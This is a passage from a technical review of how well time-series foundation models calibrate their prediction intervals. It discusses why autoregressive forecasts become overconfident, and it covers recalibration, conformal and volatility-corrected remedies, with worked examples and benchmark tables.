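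The table gives the range across the three models for 80% intervals one to four days ahead. The last column is the rolling measure from the previous section, which uses stretches of 100 consecutive forecasts.

| Series | Average coverage | Typical distance from 80% over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 78–80% | 7–8 points |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 76–80% | 8–9 points |
| Electricity demand | 72–78% | 8–10 points |
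| River flow | 74–82% | 9–12 points |

The problem is clearest in the bike rental data, where average coverage is almost exactly right but coverage at times drops below 60%. The largest forecast errors cluster in summer, when demand is highest, and coverage falls in the same months. In calmer periods the intervals contain more than 80% of the actual values, which raises the average. A rental company that relied on the average would miss that its intervals are least reliable in summer, when it most needs bikes in the right places.

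Average coverage was well below the nominal 80% in some cases. TimesFM's intervals for electricity demand covered 72% of outcomes one to four days ahead and 66% nine to sixteen days ahead. Chronos-Bolt's coverage for the river fell from 82% to 70% between the same two ranges. In such cases, much of the distance from 80% comes from low average coverage rather than variation over time. For TimesFM's electricity forecasts nine to sixteen days ahead, the typical distance was 17 percentage points, and the low average alone would produce a distance of 14.

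Chance also contributes to these distances, by about 4 points if misses are independent and by more if forecasts overlap. For ten-day forecasts of a series as persistent as the earlier autoregressive example, chance alone would produce a distance of about 8 points. The bike forecasts for nine to sixteen days ahead had distances of 8 to 10 points, so they add little evidence. The shorter forecasts in the table are stronger evidence because their windows overlap much less.

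The measure does not distinguish too much coverage from too little, or volatile periods from calm ones. The seasonal pattern in the bike data is the direct evidence that coverage falls in volatile periods. *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling* reports the same effect for several foundation models, but it also uses four real datasets and a similar correction method, so the two papers may not be independent.

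The short context may have made the problem worse. A model forecasting June from only 256 days of history has no data from the previous June and July, so it can't learn from the context that early summer is less predictable. Repeating the test with two or three years of history would show whether the models can widen their intervals in time when the context includes the same season from earlier years.

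### Why the conclusions differ

Adler and colleagues and the 14-model study both tested Chronos-Bolt Base and TiRex. In Adler and colleagues' results, the average PCE over six datasets is 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt and 0.056 for TiRex. In the 14-model study, the pooled PCE on GIFT-Eval is 0.051 for Chronos-Bolt and 0.050 for TiRex. The models did about equally well in both studies on this measure.

The patent data strongly affect this comparison. Adler and colleagues treat them as an unusually hard exception and describe the models by their results on the other five datasets, where the averages are 0.034 and 0.029. GIFT-Eval, which has 55 configurations, includes the hard ones in its averages.

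The studies also use different measures. Adler and colleagues judge the models by the pooled error. The 14-model study also reports it but bases its conclusion mainly on the errors by step and by predicted value, which can only be larger. That study has no classical baselines, so its results don't show whether a simpler method would have done better. Adler and colleagues include them, but their ARIMA results are doubtful.

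Pooling over datasets can make a model look even better calibrated. The last section's figure for t0-alpha on GIFT-Eval, at most 1.4 percentage points from nominal at every decile, pools all the datasets. The 14-model study measures the error on each dataset and then averages the errors, so t0-alpha's figure isn't directly comparable with the 14 models' results, though it seems far better than any of them.

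Which calibration figure matters depends on the decision. A retailer setting safety stocks for thousands of products needs coverage to be right on average, and the better models are close to that. A grid operator preparing for the evening peak needs coverage to be right at one hour of the day, on days with high forecasts, and often in volatile weather. Errors by step and by predicted value are more relevant to the operator, but neither study measures all of these conditions together. In both cases, the average over other people's datasets is only a starting point, since results for the same model ranged from 0.012 to 0.192 between datasets.

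### Decoder-only models trained by likelihood

Very little of this evidence comes from decoder-only Transformers that are trained by NLL and forecast by sampling, the kind of model this subject began with. Of the models in these studies, only the two sizes of Moirai-MoE are both decoder-only and trained by NLL. TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 output quantiles, Chronos-T5 has a separate encoder, and Moirai 1.1 is a masked encoder.

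Moirai-MoE's results were almost identical to those of the masked-encoder models in the same family. The Base versions had pooled errors of 0.053 and 0.054, and their errors by step and by predicted value differed by no more than 0.001. The same group developed both, with the same kind of mixture head, so the similar results suggest that a decoder-only design does not in itself damage calibration in short forecasts, though one family of models is limited evidence for a general rule.

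None of these studies measured the coverage of Lag-Llama or the original Toto, the two best-known models of this type. The 14-model study lists both in its overview of forecasting methods but tests neither. Adler and colleagues used Toto's sampling procedure for their long forecasts, but applied it to other models. Rasul and colleagues designed Lag-Llama with probabilistic forecasting as one of its main purposes, and a coverage test would show how well its prediction intervals are calibrated.

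The head-swapping experiment gives some reason to expect good calibration from both models, since Student-t heads and Student-t mixtures were as well calibrated as quantile heads. But those heads forecast every step directly from observed data, whereas Lag-Llama's intervals at step 64 also depend on how the network responds to the 63 values it has already sampled.

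## Why intervals become too narrow in long autoregressive forecasts

Feeding sampled values back into a model would not distort its intervals if every one-step distribution were exactly right. In practice, these distributions contain small errors, many models draw the values inside a patch independently, and some decoding methods discard part of the spread. Each of these problems can make intervals too narrow, and each has a different remedy.

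### A small error carried forward

Suppose a network forecasts our first-order process, which has a coefficient of 0.9 and noise of variance 1, but has learned a coefficient of 0.85. The mistake raises its average one-step negative log-likelihood by only 0.007. In the sampled paths, the effect of earlier shocks decays slightly too fast, so the variance at step h is (1 − 0.7225^h) / 0.2775 instead of (1 − 0.81^h) / 0.19. The coverage figures below average over starting values and include the error in the forecast's centre.

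| Step | True variance | Variance with 0.85 | Coverage of the nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 89% |
| 5 | 3.43 | 2.89 | 86% |
| 10 | 4.62 | 3.46 | 84% |
| 50 | 5.26 | 3.60 | 83% |

By step 10 a quarter of the variance is missing, although a test of one-step forecasts would find almost nothing wrong.

The network can also overestimate the coefficient, which makes the interval too wide. If it has learned 0.95, its variance at step 10 is 6.58 and its 90% interval covers 94%. There is some reason to expect underestimates when the context is short. A least-squares estimate of the coefficient from 64 observations with an unknown mean averages about 0.84. A pretrained network isn't a least-squares fit, but it has to infer persistence from the same limited data.

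### Histories the network has never seen

In the example above, the network makes the same mistake on real and sampled histories. A network may also behave differently on sampled histories, because teacher forcing trains it only on true past values, while sampling feeds its own outputs back as inputs. This mismatch between training and sampling is called exposure bias.

Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* that one-step training can leave long forecasts undetermined. Two networks can make the same predictions from every real history, and so have the same training loss, but produce different forecasts from step 2 onward. This happens when feeding their outputs back in creates inputs that never occur in real data, where the training loss does not constrain their predictions.

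The theorem covers models that feed back a mean, and it applies less to models that feed back samples. Even a perfect mean can be an impossible value, like the 80 kilowatts predicted for the pump that draws only 0 or 100. A perfect sampler produces only histories that the real process could have produced, so it has no exposure bias. If the sampler is imperfect, small errors can add up and gradually take it outside the range of its training data.

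Green and colleagues measured how far small networks with point feedback stray from that range. They trained a simple classifier to tell real histories from generated ones. Its accuracy generally rose with the number of steps. The rise was strong on data from an electricity transformer, moderate on a simulated chaotic series, and weak on weather data. Exposure bias is therefore likely to matter much more for some series than for others.

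### Jagged patches

The original Toto draws the 64 values of a patch independently. For a first-order process, this does not distort the intervals for later steps, because the next patch depends only on the last value of the previous one, and that value has the right marginal distribution. The forecast is wrong only for quantities that combine several steps, such as totals.

Later intervals become too narrow when the next forecast depends on several past values that were correlated but sampled independently. Suppose a patch has four steps, each with variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.8, and the next value equals their average plus noise of variance 0.5. The average of the four real values has a variance of 0.85, but the average of four independent draws has a variance of only 0.25, because high and low draws offset each other. The next value then has a variance of 0.75 instead of 1.35,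 and its nominal 90% interval covers 78%.

Other kinds of dependence have the opposite effect. If the model extends the most recent change instead of the average, independent draws make the intervals too wide, because the difference between neighbouring draws has a variance of 2 instead of 0.4. A real network also estimates a series' smoothness from its context. After 64 jagged values, it may forecast a series that is noisier than the real one, which widens the intervals, or less persistent, which narrows them at later steps.

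### Errors that the spread does not show

The spread of the sample paths comes only from the random draws, so an error that all paths share adds nothing to it. As such errors accumulate, they make the forecast less reliable without widening the intervals.

For example, suppose a model forecasts a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus noise of variance 1, and its one-step mean is 0.1 too high. At step 1, this error lowers the 90% interval's coverage by 0.2 percentage points. By step 100, it has shifted every sample path up by 10, which is one standard deviation of the forecast. The interval has the correct width but covers only 74% of outcomes.

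Errors can also pull the paths together. After a few calm draws, a network may forecast more calm, and the paths can settle into a flat line or a repeating cycle while the real uncertainty keeps growing. In other cases the paths diverge, and the intervals can become too wide. Some paths in the plots by Baron and colleagues grew exponentially. We therefore can't predict from theory whether a given model's intervals will be too narrow or too wide, so we need measurements.

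A forecast path can look realistic even as it drifts from the true values. In *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?*, Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026) studied a causal Transformer that continues simulated earthquake recordings for 240 seconds, using its own output as input. The version that predicted one token at a time kept producing waves of plausible frequency, but their timing became less accurate. The median phase error grew from 0.14 radians in the first 20 seconds to 0.58 in the last 20. In 21% of 10,000 test events, the later part of the predicted wave was upside down in at least one direction of motion. This model makes one forecast per event, so the study has no intervals. If it drew many paths with the same timing error, they would lie close together around the wrong wave, and the interval would be too narrow.

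### Spread lost at every block

Even a perfect model can produce intervals that are too narrow if the decoding method discards some of the spread each time it feeds values back. With shorter blocks, the model feeds values back more often, so this loss occurs more often. The table shows the coverage of a nominal 80% interval at step 256 of a random walk, for a perfect model that outputs nine quantiles per step. Moirai 2.0 uses expand-and-collapse, which Adler and colleagues call branching. The last column assumes that the software can draw from the full distribution.

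| Single-pass length | Median feedback | Expand and collapse | Random paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 30% | 80% |
| 64 | 48% | 56% | 80% |
| 128 | 64% | 67% | 80% |
| 256 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the software has only the nine quantiles and repeats the outermost ones, the coverage of random paths falls towards 71% as the number of blocks grows.

### A test on 256-step forecasts

Adler and colleagues measured the calibration of real models on long forecasts. They forecast 256 steps from a context of 512 on their review, sales, glucose and crime data, leaving out the heart-rate and patent series because these were too short. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0 and Moirai 2.0 had to feed their own predictions back as input. The team varied the number of steps these models forecast in a single pass between 16 and 128, and extended the forecasts either by branching or with 100 random paths. For comparison,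 they included TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without using their own predictions as input.

All the forecasts that relied on feedback were overconfident. With both decoding methods, shorter single-pass lengths gave narrower intervals and larger calibration errors. Branching was generally worse than random paths at the same length, and its centred calibration error (CCE) was often above 0.15 at lengths of 16 and 32. For a correctly centred normal forecast, a CCE of 0.15 means that the intervals are about a third too narrow, so an 80% interval covers only about 60% of outcomes.

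TiRex and YingLong tended to be better calibrated, were not clearly overconfident or underconfident, and needed far less computation. So a 256-step horizon does not in itself make intervals too narrow on these datasets.

The published errors probably understate the problem at distant steps because they average over the whole horizon, including the first block of each forecast, which involves no feedback. With a single-pass length of 128, that block makes up half of the steps.

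### Two effects of block length

In an appendix, Adler and colleagues describe two opposing effects of block length. Small errors compound each time the model takes in its own output, so longer blocks, which feed output back less often, should help. But the models treat the steps within a block as independent, so the values fed back lack the dependence of real data. This favours short blocks, since a block of one step has no internal dependence to lose.

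According to the appendix, this second bias is larger for longer blocks, but the reason given, that longer blocks leave fewer biased inputs, implies a smaller bias. The claim and the reason can both be partly right, because the bias in later steps should be largest at some intermediate block length. It disappears when blocks are one step long, because each draw then depends on the one before, and when one block covers the whole horizon, because nothing is fed back.

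In the experiment, calibration improved as block length increased from 16 to 128 steps, so the benefit of fewer rounds of feedback outweighed the harm from jagged blocks. The result doesn't show how much of that benefit came from avoiding compounded network errors. For branching, the random-walk table shows the same pattern with no network error. For random paths, the team did not specify how it drew values beyond the outermost quantiles, so missing tails may explain part of the overconfidence.

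To separate the causes, one could run a model such as Lag-Llama on simulated series with known answers. Lag-Llama samples one step at a time from a full distribution, so neither jagged patches nor missing tails could affect the result.

### Training on the model's own output

The most direct remedy for exposure bias is to feed the network its own output during training. Scheduled sampling replaces some of the true past values in the input with the network's predictions, but keeps the true next value as the training target.

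For probabilistic forecasts, this creates a mismatch between the sampled input and the training target. Suppose the bakery's model draws a busy Monday, but the real Monday was quiet. The model is then trained to predict the real Tuesday, which followed the quiet Monday, from the busy one. It learns to rely less on the previous day, even though real consecutive days are related.

In the first-order example, if half of the step-1 values in training are the model's own draws and the network cannot distinguish them from real values, its best Gaussian forecast for step 2 responds only half as strongly to the step-1 value. A larger variance compensates for this, so the step-2 interval is still right when the model samples, and a check of per-step coverage would not reveal a problem. But the correlation between the two steps falls from 0.67 to 0.33, which makes the interval for their total about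 10% too narrow.

In Green and colleagues' experiments, scheduled sampling reduced the mean squared error of long forecasts by 3–11% on the chaotic series, raised it by 4–7% on the transformer data, and hardly changed it on the weather data. When a label marked which inputs were generated, the error on the transformer data fell by 4–14% instead of rising, but the error of early weather forecasts rose by 58% (with a large margin of error). The study used point forecasts without intervals and did not measure calibration.

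Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *AROpt*, run the network on its own output for several blocks during training and add up the errors:

loss = e₁ + Σ 0.5^k × [0.9 e_{k+1} + 0.1 |e_{k+1} − e_k|]

Here e_k is the mean squared error of block k, and the sum runs over k from 1 to one less than the number of blocks. Training treats e_k inside the absolute value as a constant. If a block is more accurate than the one before it, its weight in the update drops from 1 to 0.8, not counting the discount of 0.5^k. Li and colleagues regard this gain in accuracy as a sign of inconsistent forecasts, because errors normally grow the further ahead the forecast goes.

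Networks trained with AROpt to forecast 96 steps were run eight times in a row to reach 768. In 8 of 12 comparisons on electricity, traffic and weather data, their forecasts had a lower squared error than those of networks trained conventionally for 720 steps. Only point forecasts were scored. A model's errors can grow with the horizon without its intervals widening to match, so AROpt has not yet been shown to improve calibration.

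*Mitigating Exposure Bias in Risk-Aware Time Series Forecasting with Soft Tokens* (Namazi, Dolatpour Fathkouhi and Shakeri, 2025) comes closer to a test of probabilistic forecasts. Its method, SoTra, uses a decoder-only Transformer that sorts values into bins. Instead of drawing a bin, the model feeds back an average of all the bins' representations, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Because no random draw interrupts the calculation, the team can follow ordinary training by training the network on whole forecasts of its own. The averaged input also avoids the conflict in scheduled sampling, because it represents the uncertainty about Monday's value rather than a single generated value.

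Training on whole forecasts lowered CRPS in all four tests:

| Data | With training on whole forecasts | Without | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, first trial | 15.8 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Glucose, second trial | 17.9 | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Mean blood pressure | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of training because the version in the "without" column fed back the median of five draws, which by itself reduces spread. Namazi and colleagues describe the resulting distributions as calibrated, but they report CRPS and not coverage, and CRPS can improve when forecasts become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. The method also produces no sample paths, so a user who needs an interval for a total over several steps has to add the dependence between steps separately.

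### Post-training on whole sequences

Another approach is to judge complete simulated sequences by their realism. Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), using a model that generates the stream of orders and cancellations for Google's shares. The model is a Mamba-3 network, not a Transformer, but it also samples one token at a time. The team trained a second network, the critic, to distinguish real sequences of 500 messages from generated ones, and adjusted the generator to make this harder. Because the critic compares whole sequences, the generator is never trained to match the real continuation of a history it generated itself.

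Bismuth and colleagues measured accumulated error by comparing the frequencies of real and generated tokens at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Before post-training, the divergence grew 3.1-fold between the first and last 25 messages. Afterwards it grew 2.3-fold, and the model accumulated 26% less excess divergence over the sequence (95% confidence interval 20–33%). Using the same amount of compute for more next-token training made no clear difference, which is good evidence that such training would not have solved the problem for this model.

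The method needs careful monitoring because after about 20 updates the generator began to exploit weaknesses in the critic, and realism declined. Even the selected versions reproduced the gap between buying and selling prices 34% worse than before.

Bismuth and colleagues did not measure interval coverage, and their divergence is a poor substitute because it compares frequencies pooled over thousands of starting points. A model that reproduced the market's long-run behaviour but did not use its current state could score perfectly.

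### Longer blocks and single-pass forecasts

Predicting more steps at a time reduces or removes feedback. In the earthquake study, Esmail and colleagues trained the same Transformer to predict the next four tokens instead of one. The share of forecasts whose correlation with the true wave was below 0.5 fell from 20% to 9%, and the share with an inverted wave fell from 21% to 10%. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance, and they did not measure calibration.

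Of the remedies here, only longer blocks and single-pass forecasts have direct evidence on calibration, from the 256-step test by Adler and colleagues. The evidence is clearer for longer blocks, because the test varied the single-pass length within the same models. It is less clear for single-pass forecasts, because TiRex and YingLong differ from the other three models in much more than their lack of feedback, including their training data and network design.

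Single-pass models can also lose coverage as the horizon grows. *Foundation or Formula?* tested TimesFM-3 on nine kinds of simulated series with a 48-step horizon, which the model forecasts in one pass. The model's 80% intervals covered 78.8% of outcomes over steps 1 to 12 and 76.0% over steps 25 to 48. Coverage for an automatically fitted ARIMA model fell from 76.0% to 72.0%, so the decline is not specific to neural networks.

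One of the nine series shows that a shared drift doesn't require feedback either. It was a growth curve that had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began. TimesFM-3, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 all predicted a decline, with mean forecasts of 128, 98 and 146 at step 48. Over the 48 steps, TimesFM-3's scaled error was 8.4, compared with 1.1 for a forecast that repeated the last season.

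## Correcting miscalibrated intervals

When a model's intervals miss the actual outcome too often, the easiest thing to check is how the software produces them. If the sampling settings are sound and the error remains, the forecaster can recalibrate the intervals without changing the network, by adjusting the quantiles to match how past forecasts turned out. Retraining or fine-tuning makes sense only if large errors remain after that.

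### Why the settings come first

Recalibration can't restore values that the sampler never produces, whichever quantiles of the draws it uses. If Chronos-T5's default top-k setting has cut off both ends of the bakery's distribution, sampling from all the bins restores them and takes no extra computation. Drawing more paths, or replacing median feedback with a single pass over the horizon, can also remove errors before recalibration. A correction that suits one set of settings is wrong for another, so the forecaster has to finalize the settings before collecting past forecasts.

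Widening every interval by a fixed factor, without using past forecasts, is not a reliable correction. Adler and colleagues found no consistent overconfidence across models, so a factor that helps one model will make another's intervals too wide. Choosing the factor from a few outcomes is also unreliable. *TEMPER* (2026) presents a forecasting model whose nominal 90% intervals covered only 13 of 24 outcomes (54%) in the final test period. Multiplying the widths by 1.5 raised coverage to 19 outcomes (79%), and doubling them raised it to 22 (92%), so the two factors differ by only three outcomes.

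Fine-tuning takes more work and its benefits are less certain. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence. Fine-tuning the small Chronos-T5 on each dataset made it the best model on one of its developers' benchmarks, ahead of larger versions that were not fine-tuned. In other experiments, the gains were small or vanished on smaller and more complex datasets, and neither result concerns interval coverage.

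### Relabelling the quantiles

Suppose the bakery's model predicts a mean of 100 loaves with a standard deviation of about 14, when the true standard deviation is 20. The baker replays past forecasts and counts how many outcomes fell below each quantile:

| Model's quantile level | Share of past outcomes below it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 18% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 82% |
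| 0.95 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 93% |

Eighteen percent of outcomes fell below the model's 0.10 quantile. To find the quantile level that 10% of outcomes fell below, we interpolate between the first two rows, which gives 0.02 + 0.03 × 3/5 = 0.038. The level that 90% fell below is 0.962. The corrected 80% interval therefore runs from the model's 0.038 quantile to its 0.962 quantile, and widens from 82–118 loaves to 75–125.

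Recalibration software usually fits this curve by isotonic regression, which finds the closest non-decreasing curve. When the quantiles are ordered, the fit passes through every point in the table, because any outcome below the 0.05 quantile is also below the 0.10 quantile, so the share of outcomes below each quantile already never decreases. The correction therefore interpolates between the points in the table.

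A model that outputs only the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't provide a 0.038 quantile. If 18% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile and 18% above the 0.9 quantile, the baker can keep both values and call the range between them a 64% interval. An 80% interval would have to extend beyond the values the model outputs, so the baker would need to make an assumption about the tails.

Extrapolating the correction curve into the tails is risky too. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* fitted curves to the deciles of four models and applied them to the 1% quantile. The average error was 0.077 without correction and 0.103 with isotonic regression, which extends the curve's last value outward. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced the error to 0.039. When the fit included the 1% level, isotonic regression did best, with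 an error of 0.019.

### Results for fourteen models

The same study tested recalibration on its 14 models and the 42 GIFT-Eval configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. It fitted one isotonic curve per model and dataset on the earliest 20% of each series' windows and measured calibration on the later ones. On average, the pooled error fell by 37%, the error by step by 19%, and the error conditioned on the predicted value by 15%. The models differed widely:

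| Model | Pooled error | Error by step | Conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 Large | −12% | −1% | −2% |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | −12% | −4% | −5% |
| TiRex | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Chronos-2 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Sundial | −58% | −39% | −34% |
| Chronos-T5 Base | −62% | −39% | −32% |

The models with the largest original errors improved most. For Chronos-T5, some of the improvement may come from repairing damage done by the default top-k setting, if the study left that setting in place. The better models benefited little. The error by step did not improve in 38% of combinations of model and dataset. The clearest success was Chronos-2 on daily Seattle traffic, where coverage of the 90% interval rose from 77% to 91%.

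Platt scaling and two other methods gave similar results at the levels used for fitting, so the choice of curve made little difference. The choice of calibration windows mattered much more. Fitting the curve on the oldest windows reduced the pooled error by 37%, compared with 67% for windows drawn at random from the whole period. A good part of the possible gain is therefore lost because the errors change over time, and refitting the curve on recent windows may work better than fitting it once on the oldest ones.

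Even the 37% may make the correction look slightly more effective than it is, because 11 of the 42 configurations don't test whether a correction still works in a later period. Those configurations have only one window per series, so the study held out whole series instead of early windows.

### Errors that differ by step

A single curve moves the coverage of every step in the same direction. In the earlier example, 2.5% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile at step 1 and 17.5% at step 2. Raising the level would make step 2 worse, and lowering it would make step 1 worse. The pooled share is 10%, so a curve fitted to pooled data leaves this quantile unchanged.

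The calibration study turns this into a theorem. At a given level, let A be the sum of the errors at steps with too much coverage, and B the sum at steps with too little, both as positive numbers. With H steps, the error by step is (A + B)/H and the pooled error is |A − B|/H. The difference between them is 2 × min(A, B)/H. Any single curve leaves either all of A or all of B in place, so the remaining error by step is at least min(A, B)/H. Averaging over levels gives

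error by step after relabelling ≥ ½ × (original error by step − original pooled error)

In the example, the right-hand side is ½ × (7.5 − 0) = 3.75 percentage points. This lower bound is small for most models. TiRex's would be about 0.015, but its actual error by step was 0.080, so the theorem explains only part of the disappointing results.

Relabelling can also do harm. The errors in Moirai-Small's hourly traffic forecasts change sign with the time of day, and their error by step rose from 0.105 to 0.117 after recalibration. In a case constructed for the study, every curve that removes the pooled error raises the conditioned error by almost 0.5. Such damage was rare on the real data, but recalibration barely changed the pattern in the pollution forecasts, which are too high at peaks and too low in clean air.

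Fitting a separate curve for each step avoids the theorem's limit but needs much more data. If the baker sets aside 20% of the 104 Sundays, each step has 21 outcomes, and the measured share of outcomes below a correct 0.1 quantile has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Grouping neighbouring steps with similar errors is a reasonable compromise.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with the sizes of past errors instead of quantile levels, so it can widen an interval beyond anything the model outputs. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the baker builds a 90% interval for tomorrow like this:

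1. Take n past days that the model did not train on, for example 19, and forecast each from the day before.
2. Compute the absolute error of each forecast.
3. Sort the errors and take number k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 19 errors, k is 18.
4. Suppose the 18th smallest error is 33 loaves. If tomorrow's forecast is 100, the interval is 67 to 133.

The reasoning is the same as for sample paths. If tomorrow's error is like the past ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list of all 20 errors. It therefore has an 18/20 = 90% probability of being among the lowest 18, regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. With fewer than nine past errors, k is larger than n and the interval has to be infinite.

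The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of past days as well as over outcomes. With a particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

"Like the past ones" means exactly that the errors must be exchangeable. Errors are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering (*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, 2026). Errors in time series rarely meet this condition. If the bakery's errors have a standard deviation of 10 loaves in winter and 20 in summer, an interval calibrated in winter extends 16 loaves to each side and covers only 59% of summer days. Overlapping forecasts several steps ahead also break the condition because their errors are related.

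Absolute errors give every day's interval the same width, even though some days are harder to predict than others. Conformalized quantile regression instead adjusts the model's own intervals, which can be wider on harder days. Each past day's score is the outcome's distance from the nearest end of the model's interval, counted as positive outside the interval and negative inside. For an 80% interval of 82–118, sales of 130 score 12 and sales of 100 score −18. If the score at position k is 7, the baker widens the interval by 7 loaves at each end, to 75–125. A negative score at that position would narrow the interval.

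### Foundation models and calibration data

Split conformal prediction suits pretrained forecasters because they don't need local data for training, which leaves more for calibration. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Foundation models for time series forecasting* with Lag-Llama and two versions each of Chronos and TimesFM. Given a year of hourly electricity data from Texas, the pretrained models used 512 hours as context and left 8,248 for calibration. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, left about 1,700 hours when trained on 80% of the data.

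In two tests, accurate forecasts kept the prediction intervals narrow. Given only 93 days of data, Chronos-Bolt forecast one day ahead with 90% intervals that covered 91.3% of outcomes and were 31% as wide as those of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. TimesFM 2.0 forecast weekly cash-machine withdrawals 12 weeks ahead, and its intervals covered 92.5% of outcomes and were 87% as wide as the naive ones.

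With the full year of electricity data, Chronos-Bolt and both TimesFM versions fell short of the guaranteed 90% coverage at horizons of three and seven days. Achour and colleagues blame the lack of exchangeability. Three of the pretrained models had worse coverage with a year of data than with 93 days, which fits this explanation, since more calibration data should help if old errors are as relevant as new ones. The evidence is weak, though, because each electricity result comes from 20 test windows.

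The design uses one error threshold for all steps, a weakness unrelated to exchangeability over time. The interval is therefore as wide for the first hour as for the last. Errors usually grow with the horizon, which makes the early intervals too wide and the late ones too narrow. The team also used only point forecasts, so the results don't measure the calibration of Lag-Llama's own Student-t intervals.

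### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a way to do without exchangeability in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each outcome, their method adjusts the miss rate that it uses to choose the error threshold:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.2 for an 80% interval, and α_t is the working rate for forecast t. The term err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it contained the outcome, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.004, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the rate by 0.001. The changes cancel out when there are four hits for every miss.

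The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts, the average miss rate differs from α by (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT). The working rate can't go far outside the range from zero to one. Below zero, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the next update raises the rate. Above one, the interval is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. The numerator therefore stays bounded as T grows, and the average miss rate approaches the target for any data.

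The guarantee is weak for finite T. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.005, it allows average coverage to be off by up to 16 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.6 after 10,000. It also applies only to average coverage, not to individual days, so intervals that are infinite on four days out of five and empty on the fifth meet an 80% target exactly.

The update also reacts slowly to sudden change. If the standard deviation of the bakery's errors doubles overnight, coverage of the 80% interval drops to 48%. If the method keeps using its old list of errors, coverage takes roughly 200 forecasts at γ = 0.005 to recover to 75%. Adding new errors to the list speeds this up. A step size of 0.05 would cut the wait to about 20 forecasts, but a few chance misses in a row would then produce very wide intervals. For forecasts seven days ahead, each correction is also delayed by a week.

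Later variants are designed to shorten the delay. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to the size of the change without knowing it in advance, and gives bounds on coverage over short periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method computes past errors but keeps the update rule, which preserves the long-run guarantee.

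### Volatility-corrected intervals

Adaptive conformal inference registers only whether the interval missed, so missing by one loaf and missing by a hundred have the same effect. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Jason Cho and David Matteson use the size of the error instead. They divide each past error by the standard deviation that the model's quantiles imply, and call the result e. Then they forecast the scale s of the next e with a GARCH model, a standard tool for financial volatility:

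s_t² = ω + a × e_{t−1}² + b × s_{t−1}²

Suppose ω = 0.1, a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and s is currently 1. If the next error is three times the model's standard deviation, the new s² is 0.1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.6, and the next interval is √2.6 ≈ 1.61 times as wide as the model's own. After the same miss, adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 would widen its 80% interval by only about 1% if past errors are normally distributed. The faster reaction is a drawback when the large error was a one-off, caused by a festival for example. If the following errors are of typical size, the interval is still 18% too wide four days later.

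Cho and Matteson tested the method on Chronos, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5. They used the daily bike, river, electricity and air-pollution series from the section on current models, where intervals tend to cover too few outcomes in volatile periods. The comparison includes quantile tracking, a method related to adaptive conformal inference that adjusts the interval's width directly. The table gives the typical distance from 80% coverage, in percentage points, over 100 consecutive forecasts for steps one to four. Each figure is an average over the three models.

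| Series | Model's own intervals | Adaptive conformal | Quantile tracking | Volatility-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| River flow | 10.1 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 6.1 |
| Electricity demand | 8.8 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8.1 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 6.4 |

The volatility correction comes close to the 4 points that chance alone would produce. Adaptive conformal inference gave worse local coverage than the models' own intervals for every series, model and range of steps. It did repair the long-run average, which is what it guarantees. For TimesFM's electricity forecasts nine to sixteen days ahead, it raised average coverage from 66% to 79%, and the volatility correction raised it to 80%.

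The conformal methods probably did poorly locally because they started from raw errors and so lost the model's distinction between easy and hard days, which the volatility correction keeps. Running adaptive conformal inference on the scaled errors e would show how much of the gap comes from GARCH. Cho and Matteson tried other step sizes for both conformal methods, but none consistently came close to the results of their own method.

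The better local coverage didn't generally require wider intervals. Chronos's corrected intervals for the Colorado River at short range were 11% narrower than its original ones. TimesFM's corrected intervals for electricity were 19% wider, because the original ones contained too few of the observed values.

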